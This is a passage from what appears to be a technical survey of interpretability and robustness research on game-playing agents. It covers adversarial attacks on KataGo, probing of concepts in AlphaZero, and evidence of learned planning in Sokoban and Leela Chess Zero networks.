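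It isn't always clear which of the two kinds of failure has occurred. When the opponent is stopped, the Pong agents seem to have lost the ability to return the ball. But if their paddles were moving accurately to the opponent's height, one could also say they were competently pursuing the wrong target.

A variant can also separate two cues when neither is the correct one. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those in which the red line blocked its way. The agent evidently relied more on colour than on shape, although its training had not specified which to follow.

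### Training an opponent to find weaknesses

All of these variants began with a person suspecting a particular cue. In a competitive game, a program can search for failures instead. Researchers freeze the agent they want to study and train a second agent, called an adversary, only to beat it. People can then look for a pattern in the games where the adversary makes the first agent fail.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, did this with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time. In Go, two players take turns placing stones and try to control more of the board. A player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. KataGo learned through self-play and combines tree search with a network that suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning. The measure of search is visits per move, roughly the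 number of continuations the program examines before it plays.

The adversary started from a random network. It first played earlier versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position to predict KataGo's replies, but had no access to the network's weights.

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules in use. After the researchers blocked this with a hand-written rule, the adversary lost all 1,000 test games. They then trained another adversary against the protected version.

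The new adversary found the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It won all 1,048 test games against the protected KataGo without search and 95.7% of games against it with 4,096 visits, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, it won 97.3% of games at 4,096 visits and 72% at 10 million visits, though the last figure is from only 50 games. Training this adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

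The adversary plays Go badly enough that amateurs can beat it. KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning usually stayed above 99% for most of the game, and often fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including some in which he gave the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used the attack against several other Go programs. These results fit the explanation that the programs misjudge large ring-shaped groups. If the adversary had found only a particular sequence of moves that confused one network, a person playing different moves against different programs should not have succeeded.

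As a control, the researchers also compared a position containing a ring with one that differed by a single stone, which broke the ring. The activity in KataGo's network was fairly similar up to the 25th layer but differed strongly in a few channels of the 26th. Because only one stone had changed, this comparison links the activity to the ring much more closely than comparing two unrelated positions could.

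### Defences and new attacks

KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting some self-play games, initially 0.08%, from positions with rings. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against a network playing with 32 visits. But Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the new networks, and it began winning again.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first alternated for nine rounds between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it. The second replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds its representation of the board from small neighbourhoods, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

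| Defence | Attack | Visits per move by defender | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, May 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| Same network | Same attack | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| Ring positions, December 2023 network | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Ring positions, May 2024 network | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, from the final round | 65,536 | 42% |
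| Same network | Cyclic, trained separately | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same separate attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% |

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions prevents it from capturing one back. The other attacks in the table all use rings, which vary in shape and in the stones inside them. People handle these differences easily, but the defended networks did not. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had trained on. Some also made new attacks take more compute or work less well when the defender searched more, but none stopped newly trained adversaries altogether.

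The transformer experiment also tested an explanation of the weakness. KataGo's developer had proposed that a convolutional network might learn to judge groups by a local method that fails on large rings. The transformer isn't convolutional, but it still lost 78% of its games to the retrained adversary, so the convolutional design can't be the sole cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, which may rarely give an agent a reason to explore such positions.

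These experiments included no KataGo network newer than May 2024, so they can't show whether the networks of 2025 and 2026 have the same weakness.

More recently, *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tested six defended agents in other games against 432 trained adversaries, all produced by the same method with different settings. It listed the most damaging 5% for each agent, about 22 adversaries, and compared the lists using Jaccard similarity, which is the number of adversaries on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of 22 with four adversaries in common would score 4/40 = 0.1. The similarities were low, so an agent that survives the adversaries that beat another agent may still be vulnerable to different ones.

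Another problem is that in games that aren't strictly win-or-lose, an adversary rewarded for lowering the other player's return may ruin the game for both players. In a coin-collecting game in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025), such an adversary collected no coins and every agent tested against it earned zero, so the test revealed nothing about how the agents play. The paper's method restricts the search to adversaries that play rationally. These adversaries found real weaknesses without sabotaging the game.

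Training an adversary can also take a lot of compute. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes a method called MADRID that takes less, because it searches directly for game settings in which an agent does badly and trains no opponent.

### Rare failures and ordinary wins

The cyclic attack is not evidence that KataGo could never really play Go or that its earlier wins were luck. ELF OpenGo, an older program that KataGo has beaten, won all 20 of its games against four leading professionals. If each game had been a coin toss, the chance of winning all 20 would have been about one in a million.

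A program's overall win rate is an average over the positions that its opponents create. Suppose that a vulnerable ring appears in one ordinary game in 10,000, and that KataGo loses every game in which one appears. This would lower its win rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. But KataGo would lose nearly every game against an adversary that creates a ring in nearly every game. Because the adversary makes rings so much more common, its win rate is very little evidence of how well KataGo plays in the other 9,999 games.

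The attack does rule out one explanation of those games, that KataGo judges whether groups are safe by a method that works on every shape. Its method must be reliable on the shapes that occur in ordinary play but unreliable on large rings. Finding out how KataGo judges ordinary groups would require testing it on them, for instance by adding or removing a stone that should decide whether a group survives.

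The Pong result applies more widely because the opponent's paddle is on the screen in every rally. When the researchers stopped that paddle, most agents could no longer return the ball consistently, so they had probably been relying on the paddle in their ordinary wins too. Those wins weren't luck, since the paddle is an excellent guide to the ball as long as the opponent keeps following it.

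## Finding game concepts inside the network

Changing a game shows which features of a position affect an agent's choices, but not how its network represents them. Researchers can study the representation by training probes, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues did to estimate their foraging agents' locations. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022) used probes to look for more than a hundred human chess concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess entirely through self-play.

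Like KataGo, AlphaZero combines tree search with a neural network that gives each move a probability and estimates the game's outcome. McGrath and colleagues studied the network without the search. The network has 20 main layers, and each layer produces 16,384 numbers, called activations, for every position.

### How a linear probe works

Training a probe for one concept and one layer takes five steps:

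1. Collect positions. McGrath and colleagues took theirs from 100,000 human games and removed duplicates.
2. Label each position with the concept's value. For "has both bishops", a short program assigns 1 if the player to move has both and 0 otherwise.
3. Run the network on each position and record the layer's activations.
4. Fit the probe on one set of positions (up to 100,000 here), leaving the network's own weights unchanged.
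5. Score the probe on positions it was not fitted to (30,000 here).

The probe is a weighted sum of the activations z₁, z₂ and so on:

g(z) = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + b

Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b to minimise

(1/N) Σ (c − g(z))² + λ Σ |wᵢ|

where c is the concept's true value and N is the number of positions. The second term penalises large weights and pushes most of them to zero, so the probe relies on a small share of the activations. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers convert the weighted sum into a probability. They keep the probe this simple because a more powerful one could work out the concept for itself from the positions of the pieces.

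The score for a numerical concept is

r² = 1 − Σ (c − g(z))² / Σ (c − c̄)²

where c̄ is the concept's average value. If the true values in four positions are 0, 2, 4 and 6 and the probe gives 1, 2, 4 and 5, then r² = 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. A probe that always gave the average would score 0. For yes-or-no concepts, the researchers use equal numbers of positive and negative examples and rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1.

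A probe's high score means little without a comparison. The number of pawns can be counted directly from the network's input, so a probe for it would succeed even if training had taught the network nothing. McGrath and colleagues therefore also fitted probes to the raw input and to the network before training. They needed the untrained network because even random weights spread the input over many more numbers, which can make a concept easier to decode. They also replaced the labels with random numbers, and the probes scored zero everywhere.

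The input already contains all the information about the board, so the network can't add any. When a probe scores higher on a trained layer than on the input, the network has put that information into a form that a weighted sum can extract.

### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Many of the concepts came from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine that calculates separate scores for things like material (the value of the pieces), mobility, king safety and threats. The researchers programmed another 116 themselves, including forks, pins and details of pawn structure. They fitted a separate probe for every concept at every layer, in copies of the network saved during a million training steps.

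For many concepts, the scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, they typically increased over the first 10 layers and then levelled off. A longer version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), reports that from 64,000 steps onwards, the probe for Stockfish's overall evaluation had an r² above 0.75 after 10 layers. A second training run produced similar patterns.

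There were exceptions. The score for whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move kept rising through the whole network. Some concepts, many of them to do with pawns, were hard to decode in any layer. Scores for Stockfish's measures of threats and material imbalance peaked in early layers and fell sharply in later ones. Either the network had used this information and discarded it, or it had stored it in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar decline in a different kind of chess network, where accuracy fell from up to 85% in early layers to between 50% and 65% in deeper ones.

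McGrath and colleagues examined the positions where the probe's prediction of Stockfish's evaluation was most wrong. In all 12 of these where the prediction was too favourable to White, White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation can ignore a capture in progress because its search continues until the exchange is over. AlphaZero's search may stop halfway through, so its network benefits from taking the capture into account.

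To relate the concepts to the network's output, the researchers predicted its estimate of the outcome, v, from the concept values alone:

v ≈ tanh(w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + b)

Tanh keeps the result between −1 and 1. When the only concepts were the differences in the number of each piece, the weights settled after about 128,000 training steps near the values that beginners learn, such as nine pawns for a queen. With broader concepts, material became important early, while mobility, king safety and threats gained most of their weight from 32,000 steps onwards. These weights show which concepts are associated with a high estimate, but not which ones the network uses to calculate it.

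### Openings and an expert's reading

The network's opening moves changed during the same period. It initially gave all 20 possible first moves about the same probability. Between 25,000 and 60,000 steps, it quickly came to favour moves that people also consider good. The researchers measured the variety of its first moves by their entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each move. This fell from 4.32 bits, equivalent to 20 equally likely moves, to an average of 2.86 bits, equivalent to about seven. In recorded human games, entropy rose from 0.33 bits before 1800 to 1.87 bits at the end of the twentieth century.

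McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network had by then learned the concepts it needed to recognise good openings. The timing fits this explanation, but almost everything about the network was improving at the time.

Networks trained with different seeds also disagreed about openings. The Ruy Lopez is a common opening in which Black has two main replies that many experts consider equally good. Four training runs gave them these probabilities:

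| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight to f6 | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Pawn to a6 | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

The knight move is equally good in both runs, so its quality alone can't explain why run 2 prefers it. An explanation would also have to involve something that differs between the runs.

Before seeing the other results, Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the paper's authors, studied games between versions of the network saved at different stages of training. He thought the 16,000-step network lost to the 32,000-step one because it valued pieces poorly in complicated exchanges. He found that the 64,000-step network handled king safety better than the 32,000-step one, and that the 128,000-step network was better still at assessing which attacks would succeed. His assessment agrees with the order in which material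 and king safety became important in predicting the network's estimates.

Kramnik also thought that the networks learned tactics, such as forcing the win of a piece, before long-term positional play. To test this, the researchers took each pair of training stages and had the saved networks play 1,000 games from tactical openings and 1,000 from quieter ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, the network gained 365 Elo points in the tactical games and 343 in the quieter ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it gained 152 and 123. McGrath and colleagues call this circumstantial evidence. It is weak, because if positional skill develops later, one might expect the second period to bring a larger gain in the quieter games than in the tactical ones, and it didn't. Quiet openings also led to more draws, which can make a difference in skill look smaller.

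### Doubts about probing

McGrath and colleagues discuss several problems with their method. There is no threshold of r² above which a network counts as representing a concept. A low score may mean that the information is missing, that it is spread over more activations than the probe can use, or that the network evaluates the position differently from Stockfish. The last possibility is especially likely for concepts such as threats, which depend on both facts about the board and judgments about how much those facts matter.

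A probe can also score well by detecting something that is only correlated with the concept. Suppose that players in the database who have castled usually have safe kings. A probe for king safety could then score well by detecting castling, even on new positions from the same database. Testing it on positions where a castled king is in danger would expose the mistake.

Changing one concept without changing others is hard. Moving a piece to remove a threat to the queen may also change mobility, king safety and material. Researchers can alter the network's activations instead, but the altered values may be unlike any the network normally produces.

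### Searching for concepts that people don't know

A probe can only detect concepts that someone has thought to label. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) looks for concepts that AlphaZero has learned but people may not have.

They started from AlphaZero's search, which compares many possible continuations of a position. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a clearly worse line that it had rejected, and recorded the network's activations at every step t of both. They then looked for a list of weights v, called a concept vector, that gives the preferred line a higher score throughout:

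minimise Σ |vᵢ| such that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations in the preferred and rejected lines, and v · z is the sum of the activations weighted by v. A vector of zeros would satisfy these inequalities, so the search has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a minimum gap. Minimising the weights keeps the vector simple. For plans that prevent something, such as the loss of a piece, the researchers reversed the inequality. They also added rejected lines that branched off later, to make a vector less likely to fit by accident.

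This produced far more vectors than anyone could study, so they filtered them in two ways:

- **Teachability.** They found positions that fit a vector, then took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of them. They trained this student to copy the final version's moves on some of the positions and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they trained the student on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
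- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild each vector from patterns of activation that occur in AlphaZero's games, and again from patterns that occur in grandmasters' games. They kept a vector only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts.

Out of every 1,000 vectors, about 17 would pass both filters. But training students on a concept's positions also improved their performance on random positions more than training them on random positions did. Some of the concept's positions may be good training material whether or not they share a concept. A vector can also pass the novelty test if it represents an idea that grandmasters know but rarely get to use.

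### Teaching the concepts to grandmasters

Schut and colleagues then tested whether four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, could learn the concepts. In phase 1, each player tried to find the best move in a set of puzzles, with four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In phase 2, the player saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations. In phase 3, the player tried new puzzles for the same concepts. The players never received a name or description of any concept, and an answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

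| Grandmaster | Phase 1 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a sensible square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move near Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. The pawn move weakened the king's position, which let White sacrifice the queen a few moves later and come out better. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles for that concept in phase 1 and two of four in phase 3. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't clear exactly what the puzzles for this concept have in common.

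Altogether, the players solved 13 of 52 puzzles before seeing AlphaZero's play and 24 of 51 afterwards. Results improved for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and got worse for 2. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a reported standard error of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because the usual calculation from 13 whole-number changes with this pattern gives at least 0.3. The average gain would still be more than twice the standard error, but the 13 results come from only four people. If each player had been equally likely to improve or get worse, all four would have improved one time in 16.

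Practice could explain some or all of the gain, because every player saw AlphaZero's solutions before taking the phase 3 test. After a dozen puzzles in which the natural move was often wrong, a strong player might start looking for unusual moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that players at this level already look for such moves. They assigned puzzles to phases at random, so they didn't deliberately make one phase harder, but with only four puzzles per concept, one phase's puzzles could easily have been harder by chance.

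A better experiment would show each player AlphaZero's solutions for only half of the concepts, then test the player on all of them. If the players improved equally on both halves, practice or a general change of approach could explain the gains. A larger improvement on the concepts they had studied would be evidence that they had learned those concepts in particular.

The study shows that four of the world's best players became better at predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions they hadn't seen. That is a demanding test for any explanation, although nobody can put this one into words.

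### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is another way to look for concepts without labelling them first. It is a small network that learns to rewrite another network's activations as a longer list of numbers, called features, most of which are zero at any moment. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable concept. *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies one to an agent that plays the Game of Hidden Rules.

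The player clears nine objects from a board by putting each into one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines which bucket accepts each shape. This experiment had two possible rules, and no shape went into the same bucket under both. For example, circles went into bucket 0 under one rule and bucket 1 under the other. The agent usually started by following one rule and switched to the other if the game rejected its move.

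The autoencoder turns the agent's activations h into features z, then uses z to produce a reconstruction ĥ. It trains to minimise

‖ĥ − h‖² + β Σ zᵢ + α ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖²

The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most features at zero. In the third term, ℓ is the agent's scores for its possible actions, and ℓ̂ is a prediction of those scores from the features.

Tan and colleagues compared the features with simple concepts, such as "the agent chose a star" or "the agent chose bucket 2". A feature's precision is how often a decision involves the concept when the feature is active. For each concept, they selected all features with a precision of at least 0.8 and measured coverage (which they call recall) as the share of the concept's decisions on which at least one selected feature was active. They also calculated the precision of each selected group as a whole.

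| Concepts | Coverage | Precision of the group |
|---|---|---|
| Four shapes | 0.785 | 0.722 |
| Four buckets | 1.000 | 0.513 |

The perfect coverage for buckets is less impressive because the groups are also often active when the agent chooses a different bucket. If the agent chose bucket 2 in 250 of 1,000 decisions, a group with these scores would be active in all 250, but also in about 237 others. Each feature may be active in only a few of those other decisions, but when many features are active in different ones, the errors add up across the group.

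Some individual features had a clearer meaning. One was most active at the start of a game, when the agent put a circle into bucket 1. These moves succeeded about half the time, as expected if the agent was testing one of the two rules. However, the concepts in the table describe the agent's own actions, and the autoencoder was trained partly to predict those actions, so its training directly favored features that matched them. Tan and colleagues report no comparison with an untrained agent, and they didn't change any features to see whether the agent would act differently.

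### Information that the policy may not use

A network can contain information that has no effect on its choices. Suppose a layer has two activations, one that tracks the floor of a maze and one that tracks the pill, and the next layer gives the pill activation a weight of zero. A probe could read the pill's position perfectly, but the agent would turn the same way wherever the pill was.

A successful probe shows that information is present in a readable form, but researchers have to change the activations that carry it to find out whether the policy uses it. For example, Déletang and colleagues' agent A followed the floor, but the pill is also part of its input. A probe could probably find the pill's position in an early layer, even in mazes where the floor is misleading.

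## Testing whether the network plans ahead

A probe estimated where the foraging agents in ForageWorld would be many steps later, but a probe can do this even if an agent has made no plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) use a stricter standard, counting an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and chooses its next action on that basis.

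The alternative to planning is a learned reaction, where the network chooses a move directly from features of the current position. For example, a chess network might have learned that a knight move that attacks two pieces at once is usually good. It could then play such a move without representing anything that happens afterwards.

A network might play well by only reacting to the current position, so strong play doesn't show that it plans ahead. In noughts and crosses, for example, a program could look up the best move for every position in a table prepared in advance. It would never lose, but it would do no planning during the game. Chess has far too many positions for a table, but a network might learn reactions general enough to cover most of the positions it meets. A long series of good moves doesn't show planning either, because reacting well at each step would also produce it.

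### Patching and steering

Researchers can test whether a network uses the information in its activations by changing them while the network runs. One method, activation patching, copies activations from one run into another:

1. Run the network on a "clean" position and record its output.
2. Change one detail of the position, such as a single piece, and run the network on this "corrupted" version.
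3. Run the clean position again, but replace the activations in one place with those from the corrupted run.
4. Measure how much the output changes.

In chess, the usual measure is the drop in the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that move. If p falls from 50% to 13%, the log odds fall by about 1.9.

A large drop shows that the output depended on information in those activations that differs between the two positions. That information could still be something simple, such as whether a piece is under attack, so the choice of corruption matters.

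Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations instead:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations, v is the direction and α is the strength of the edit. The weights of a probe can serve as v, since adding them raises the probe's score for the concept. If the agent then acts as though the concept were true, activity in that direction can influence its choices. A random direction of the same length makes a good control, because any large enough edit may change the agent's behavior.

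### A plan stored on the squares of a puzzle

Bush and colleagues applied these ideas to Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small warehouse. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the level unsolvable.

They trained a DRC (deep repeated ConvLSTM) agent, a type that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. DRC agents learn with a model-free algorithm, yet they outperform some agents that plan with an explicit model of the game. The network has three recurrent layers, and each keeps 32 numbers in memory for every square of the 8-by-8 grid. A layer updates each square's numbers using those of the neighbouring squares. All three layers run three times before every move, and researchers call each run a tick.

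The researchers guessed that a network built like this would store a plan square by square. They defined two concepts, each with the possible values up, down, left, right and never:

- **Agent approach direction:** the direction from which the agent will next step onto this square.
- **Box push direction:** the direction in which the agent will next push a box off this square.

The correct values depend only on what happens in the rest of the game, so the researchers labelled the squares from recordings of finished games. They trained linear probes on 3,000 games and tested them on another 1,000. Each of the smallest probes received just the 32 numbers for one square in one layer.

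Most squares have the value "never", so a probe that always answered "never" would have high accuracy. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score. The F1 score for each value combines the share of the probe's answers of that value that are right with the share of squares with that value that it finds. The macro score is the average of the F1 scores for the five values. If 90% of squares were "never", a probe that always answered "never" would be 90% accurate, but its macro F1 would be only 0.19.

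The probes did far better with the network's memory than with the raw observation. Adding the surrounding squares helped the probes on the raw observation a lot but hardly helped those on the memory. The network therefore seems to store the information about each square at that square's position in its memory.

When the researchers drew the probes' predictions as arrows on the board, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at a time. In one level, the arrows first traced an obvious route that didn't work, then switched to a longer one. In another, the route from one box switched to a different target.

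Bush and colleagues interpret these changes as the agent evaluating its plans. The examples are consistent with that, but the arrows show only that the stored route changed. Researchers would have to look at the connections between the activations to find out why.

### Edits that redirected the agent

Bush and colleagues next tested whether the stored routes affect what the agent does. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally used the short one. In some levels the routes were for the agent itself, and in others they were for a box. They made 25 levels of each kind and turned these into 200 by rotating and reflecting them.

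For each level, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction vector to the square where the long route began. They repeated the "never" edit at every step, but stopped the direction edit once the agent or box had taken the first step. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Layer | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
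|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's path | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's path | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's path | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The figures are averages over five sets of vectors, and the random vectors were similar in length to the probes' vectors. The random vectors' results varied widely. For the agent's path in layer 3, the standard deviation was 37.9 percentage points, so at least one random set must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. Perhaps disrupting the squares on the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way.

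The edits to the box's path in layer 3 are therefore the most convincing. Random disturbance almost never produced the long route in that layer, while the probe's vectors produced it four times out of five. In the examples the researchers show, the arrows on the rest of the board also changed to fit the new route.

These levels were much simpler than ordinary ones. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested another DRC agent on difficult levels from a standard collection. They used an edit that changes the activations only as much as necessary:

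h′ = h + (p / ‖p‖²) × max(0, α − p · h)

where p holds the probe's weights for a direction and p · h is its current score. With α at 30, a score of 12 would rise by 18, and a score of 35 would stay the same.

A probe can predict an agent's behaviour well and still be a poor guide to what controls it. In one study, a probe for box directions predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps in advance, and using it to edit the network's activations produced the intended move 49.3% of the time. The probe for the agent's own directions had an F1 score of 72.3%, not far below the box probe's 86.4%, but edits based on it worked only 7.1% of the time.

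The edits usually failed when the new move would have trapped a box, as you would expect if the agent plans ahead. When the researchers tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any of them worked without trapping a box, the success rate rose to 82.5% for the box probe and 20.7% for the agent probe. These rates aren't comparable with the averages, because three attempts make success easier.

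### The benefit of extra thinking time

If an agent builds its plan over many ticks, it should play better with more ticks before its first move. Bush and colleagues held their agent still for five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' scores rose over this period, meaning the stored routes increasingly matched the agent's later moves.

They also tested versions of the network saved every million steps during the first 50 million steps of training. The ability to solve more levels with extra time appeared at about the same stage as the two concepts. This is weaker evidence than the edits, because many abilities improve together during training.

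Taufeeque and colleagues found that letting the agent wait for six extra steps raised its success rate by 4.7%. In the levels it solved only with the extra steps, the agent without them had pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. But extra time could help any recurrent network that needs several rounds of computation to process an image, even one that doesn't plan. The evidence for planning is stronger because the routes stored in the network also became longer and more accurate while the agent waited.

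The same agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that circling gave the network time to finish its plan. They recorded 13,702 of these cycles, most of which started within the first five steps of a level. The stored plans were worse than usual when a cycle began. They improved by 0.96 points of F1 per step during cycles, compared with 0.60 at matching times in other games.

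Two interventions support this explanation. Holding the agent still for six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early cycles. Replacing a cycle with an equally long pause left the agent's subsequent moves unchanged for at least 30 steps in at least 60% of levels. Some cycles may still be accidental, but most are not wasted movement.

### How the network builds a route

Bush and colleagues used probes to find the plan, but a probe combines many activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) examined the activations one channel at a time. A channel is one of the 32 numbers that a layer stores for every square, so the three layers have 96 channels. The researchers interpreted 59 of them as parts of a route. For example, one channel is active on the squares from which the agent will push a box to the right.

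To check this, they erased what these path channels had stored from earlier steps but let the network recalculate the channels from the current observation. The share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels in the same way reduced it by 10.5%, while erasing 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't explain the difference between the two groups.

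The researchers also edited channels directly to make the agent take a different action, and compared the results with those of the earlier probes:

| What they edited | Success |
|---|---|
| Channels for box movement | 86.3% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Channels for agent movement | 53.2% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |
| Channels for the next action, just before the output | 99.7% |

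The last figure is weak evidence about planning, because those channels feed the part of the network that chooses the action. The figures for agent movement are more informative. The researchers think the probe did worse because it also gave weight to channels that were only correlated with the route.

Being able to read the plan from single channels let researchers study the connections that build it. Suppose a box is in column 2 and its target is in column 6 of the same row. In a simplified version of the process, the network first activates the "push right" channel at column 2, where the box is, and at column 5, next to the target. Some connections then extend this activity one square to the right, to column 3, and others extend it one square to the left, to column 4. The route is now complete because the channel is active at every square from which the box must move right. Weaker connections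 pass activity between channels for different directions, which lets a route turn a corner.

Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which the same connections carry back along the route. This weakens the route and allows another to replace it. If two routes send a box in different directions from the same square, the channels suppress each other until only the stronger one stays active. The researchers built a level with two equally good routes and cut the connections between the competing channels. Both routes then stayed active.

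Their account also predicted that if long routes fade before they are complete, strengthening the connections that extend them should help. The agent had trained only on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer walls, but multiplying those connections' weights by 1.4 let it solve a 40-by-40 level.

This is good evidence that the agent plans, as Bush and colleagues define planning. The network stores future moves, its connections encode where each push leads, and it selects possible routes over impossible ones. But it may not plan by comparing expected returns. The agent loses points with every step, yet the activity doesn't get weaker on longer routes. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that one reaches the box first, and the researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

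Whether this counts as search is less clear. The 2024 study defined search as generating several plans, evaluating their outcomes and choosing the best. The researchers concluded with low confidence that the agent doesn't do this, having found no stored value for each plan. The later study found that partial routes compete by strength of activity, which is at least a simple kind of evaluation. Its main analysis covers one network, in which 21 channels remain unexplained, but the researchers found the same kinds of connections in four other networks trained with different seeds.

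### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess is harder to study because nobody has a complete account of how a strong chess network chooses a move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of planning in Leela Chess Zero, a program similar to AlphaZero. The paper studies only the network that suggests moves, with the program's tree search switched off. This network is a transformer with 15 layers and about 109 million weights, and it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares.

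Jenner and colleagues tested whether the chess network Leela looks ahead, meaning that it represents a future move and uses it to choose the present one. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn captures it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They call the rook's move the third move because they count each player's turn separately. If Leela looks ahead, its activations on h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move.

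They began with 900,000 puzzles from the website Lichess, each with one winning first move. They removed the puzzles that a weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple reactions might be enough to solve those, and the ones that Leela itself got wrong. This left about 22,500. For each remaining puzzle, they searched for a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's output but had little effect on the weaker network's. This made patching more likely to detect something only the stronger network computes.

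The researchers then patched one square at a time. In layer 10, patching the square where the third move would land reduced the log odds of the correct first move by an average of 1.88. The largest effect among the other squares in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the one where the first move lands, averaged 0.55.

They also found a component that passes this information back to the first move. Attention heads move information between positions in a transformer, which here are squares. Each head has a table of 64 × 64 = 4,096 weights that determine how much information each square receives from every other. In one head in layer 12, the researchers zeroed the single weight that links the third move's square to the first move's square. In more than 10% of puzzles, this reduced the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 18%. Zeroing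 the other 4,095 weights together had much less effect.

A probe predicted the third move's destination square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy of the network. A probe on a weaker trained network would also have been a useful comparison.

Together these results are strong evidence that Leela uses information about future moves in some positions. They don't show how often it does so in ordinary games, because the researchers kept only 2.5% of the puzzles and chose them to make look-ahead likely. The selection also favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture the piece, in 83% of the chosen puzzles, compared with 47% of the original set. The effects were weaker in puzzles where the reply landed on a different square.

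### Longer and alternative lines

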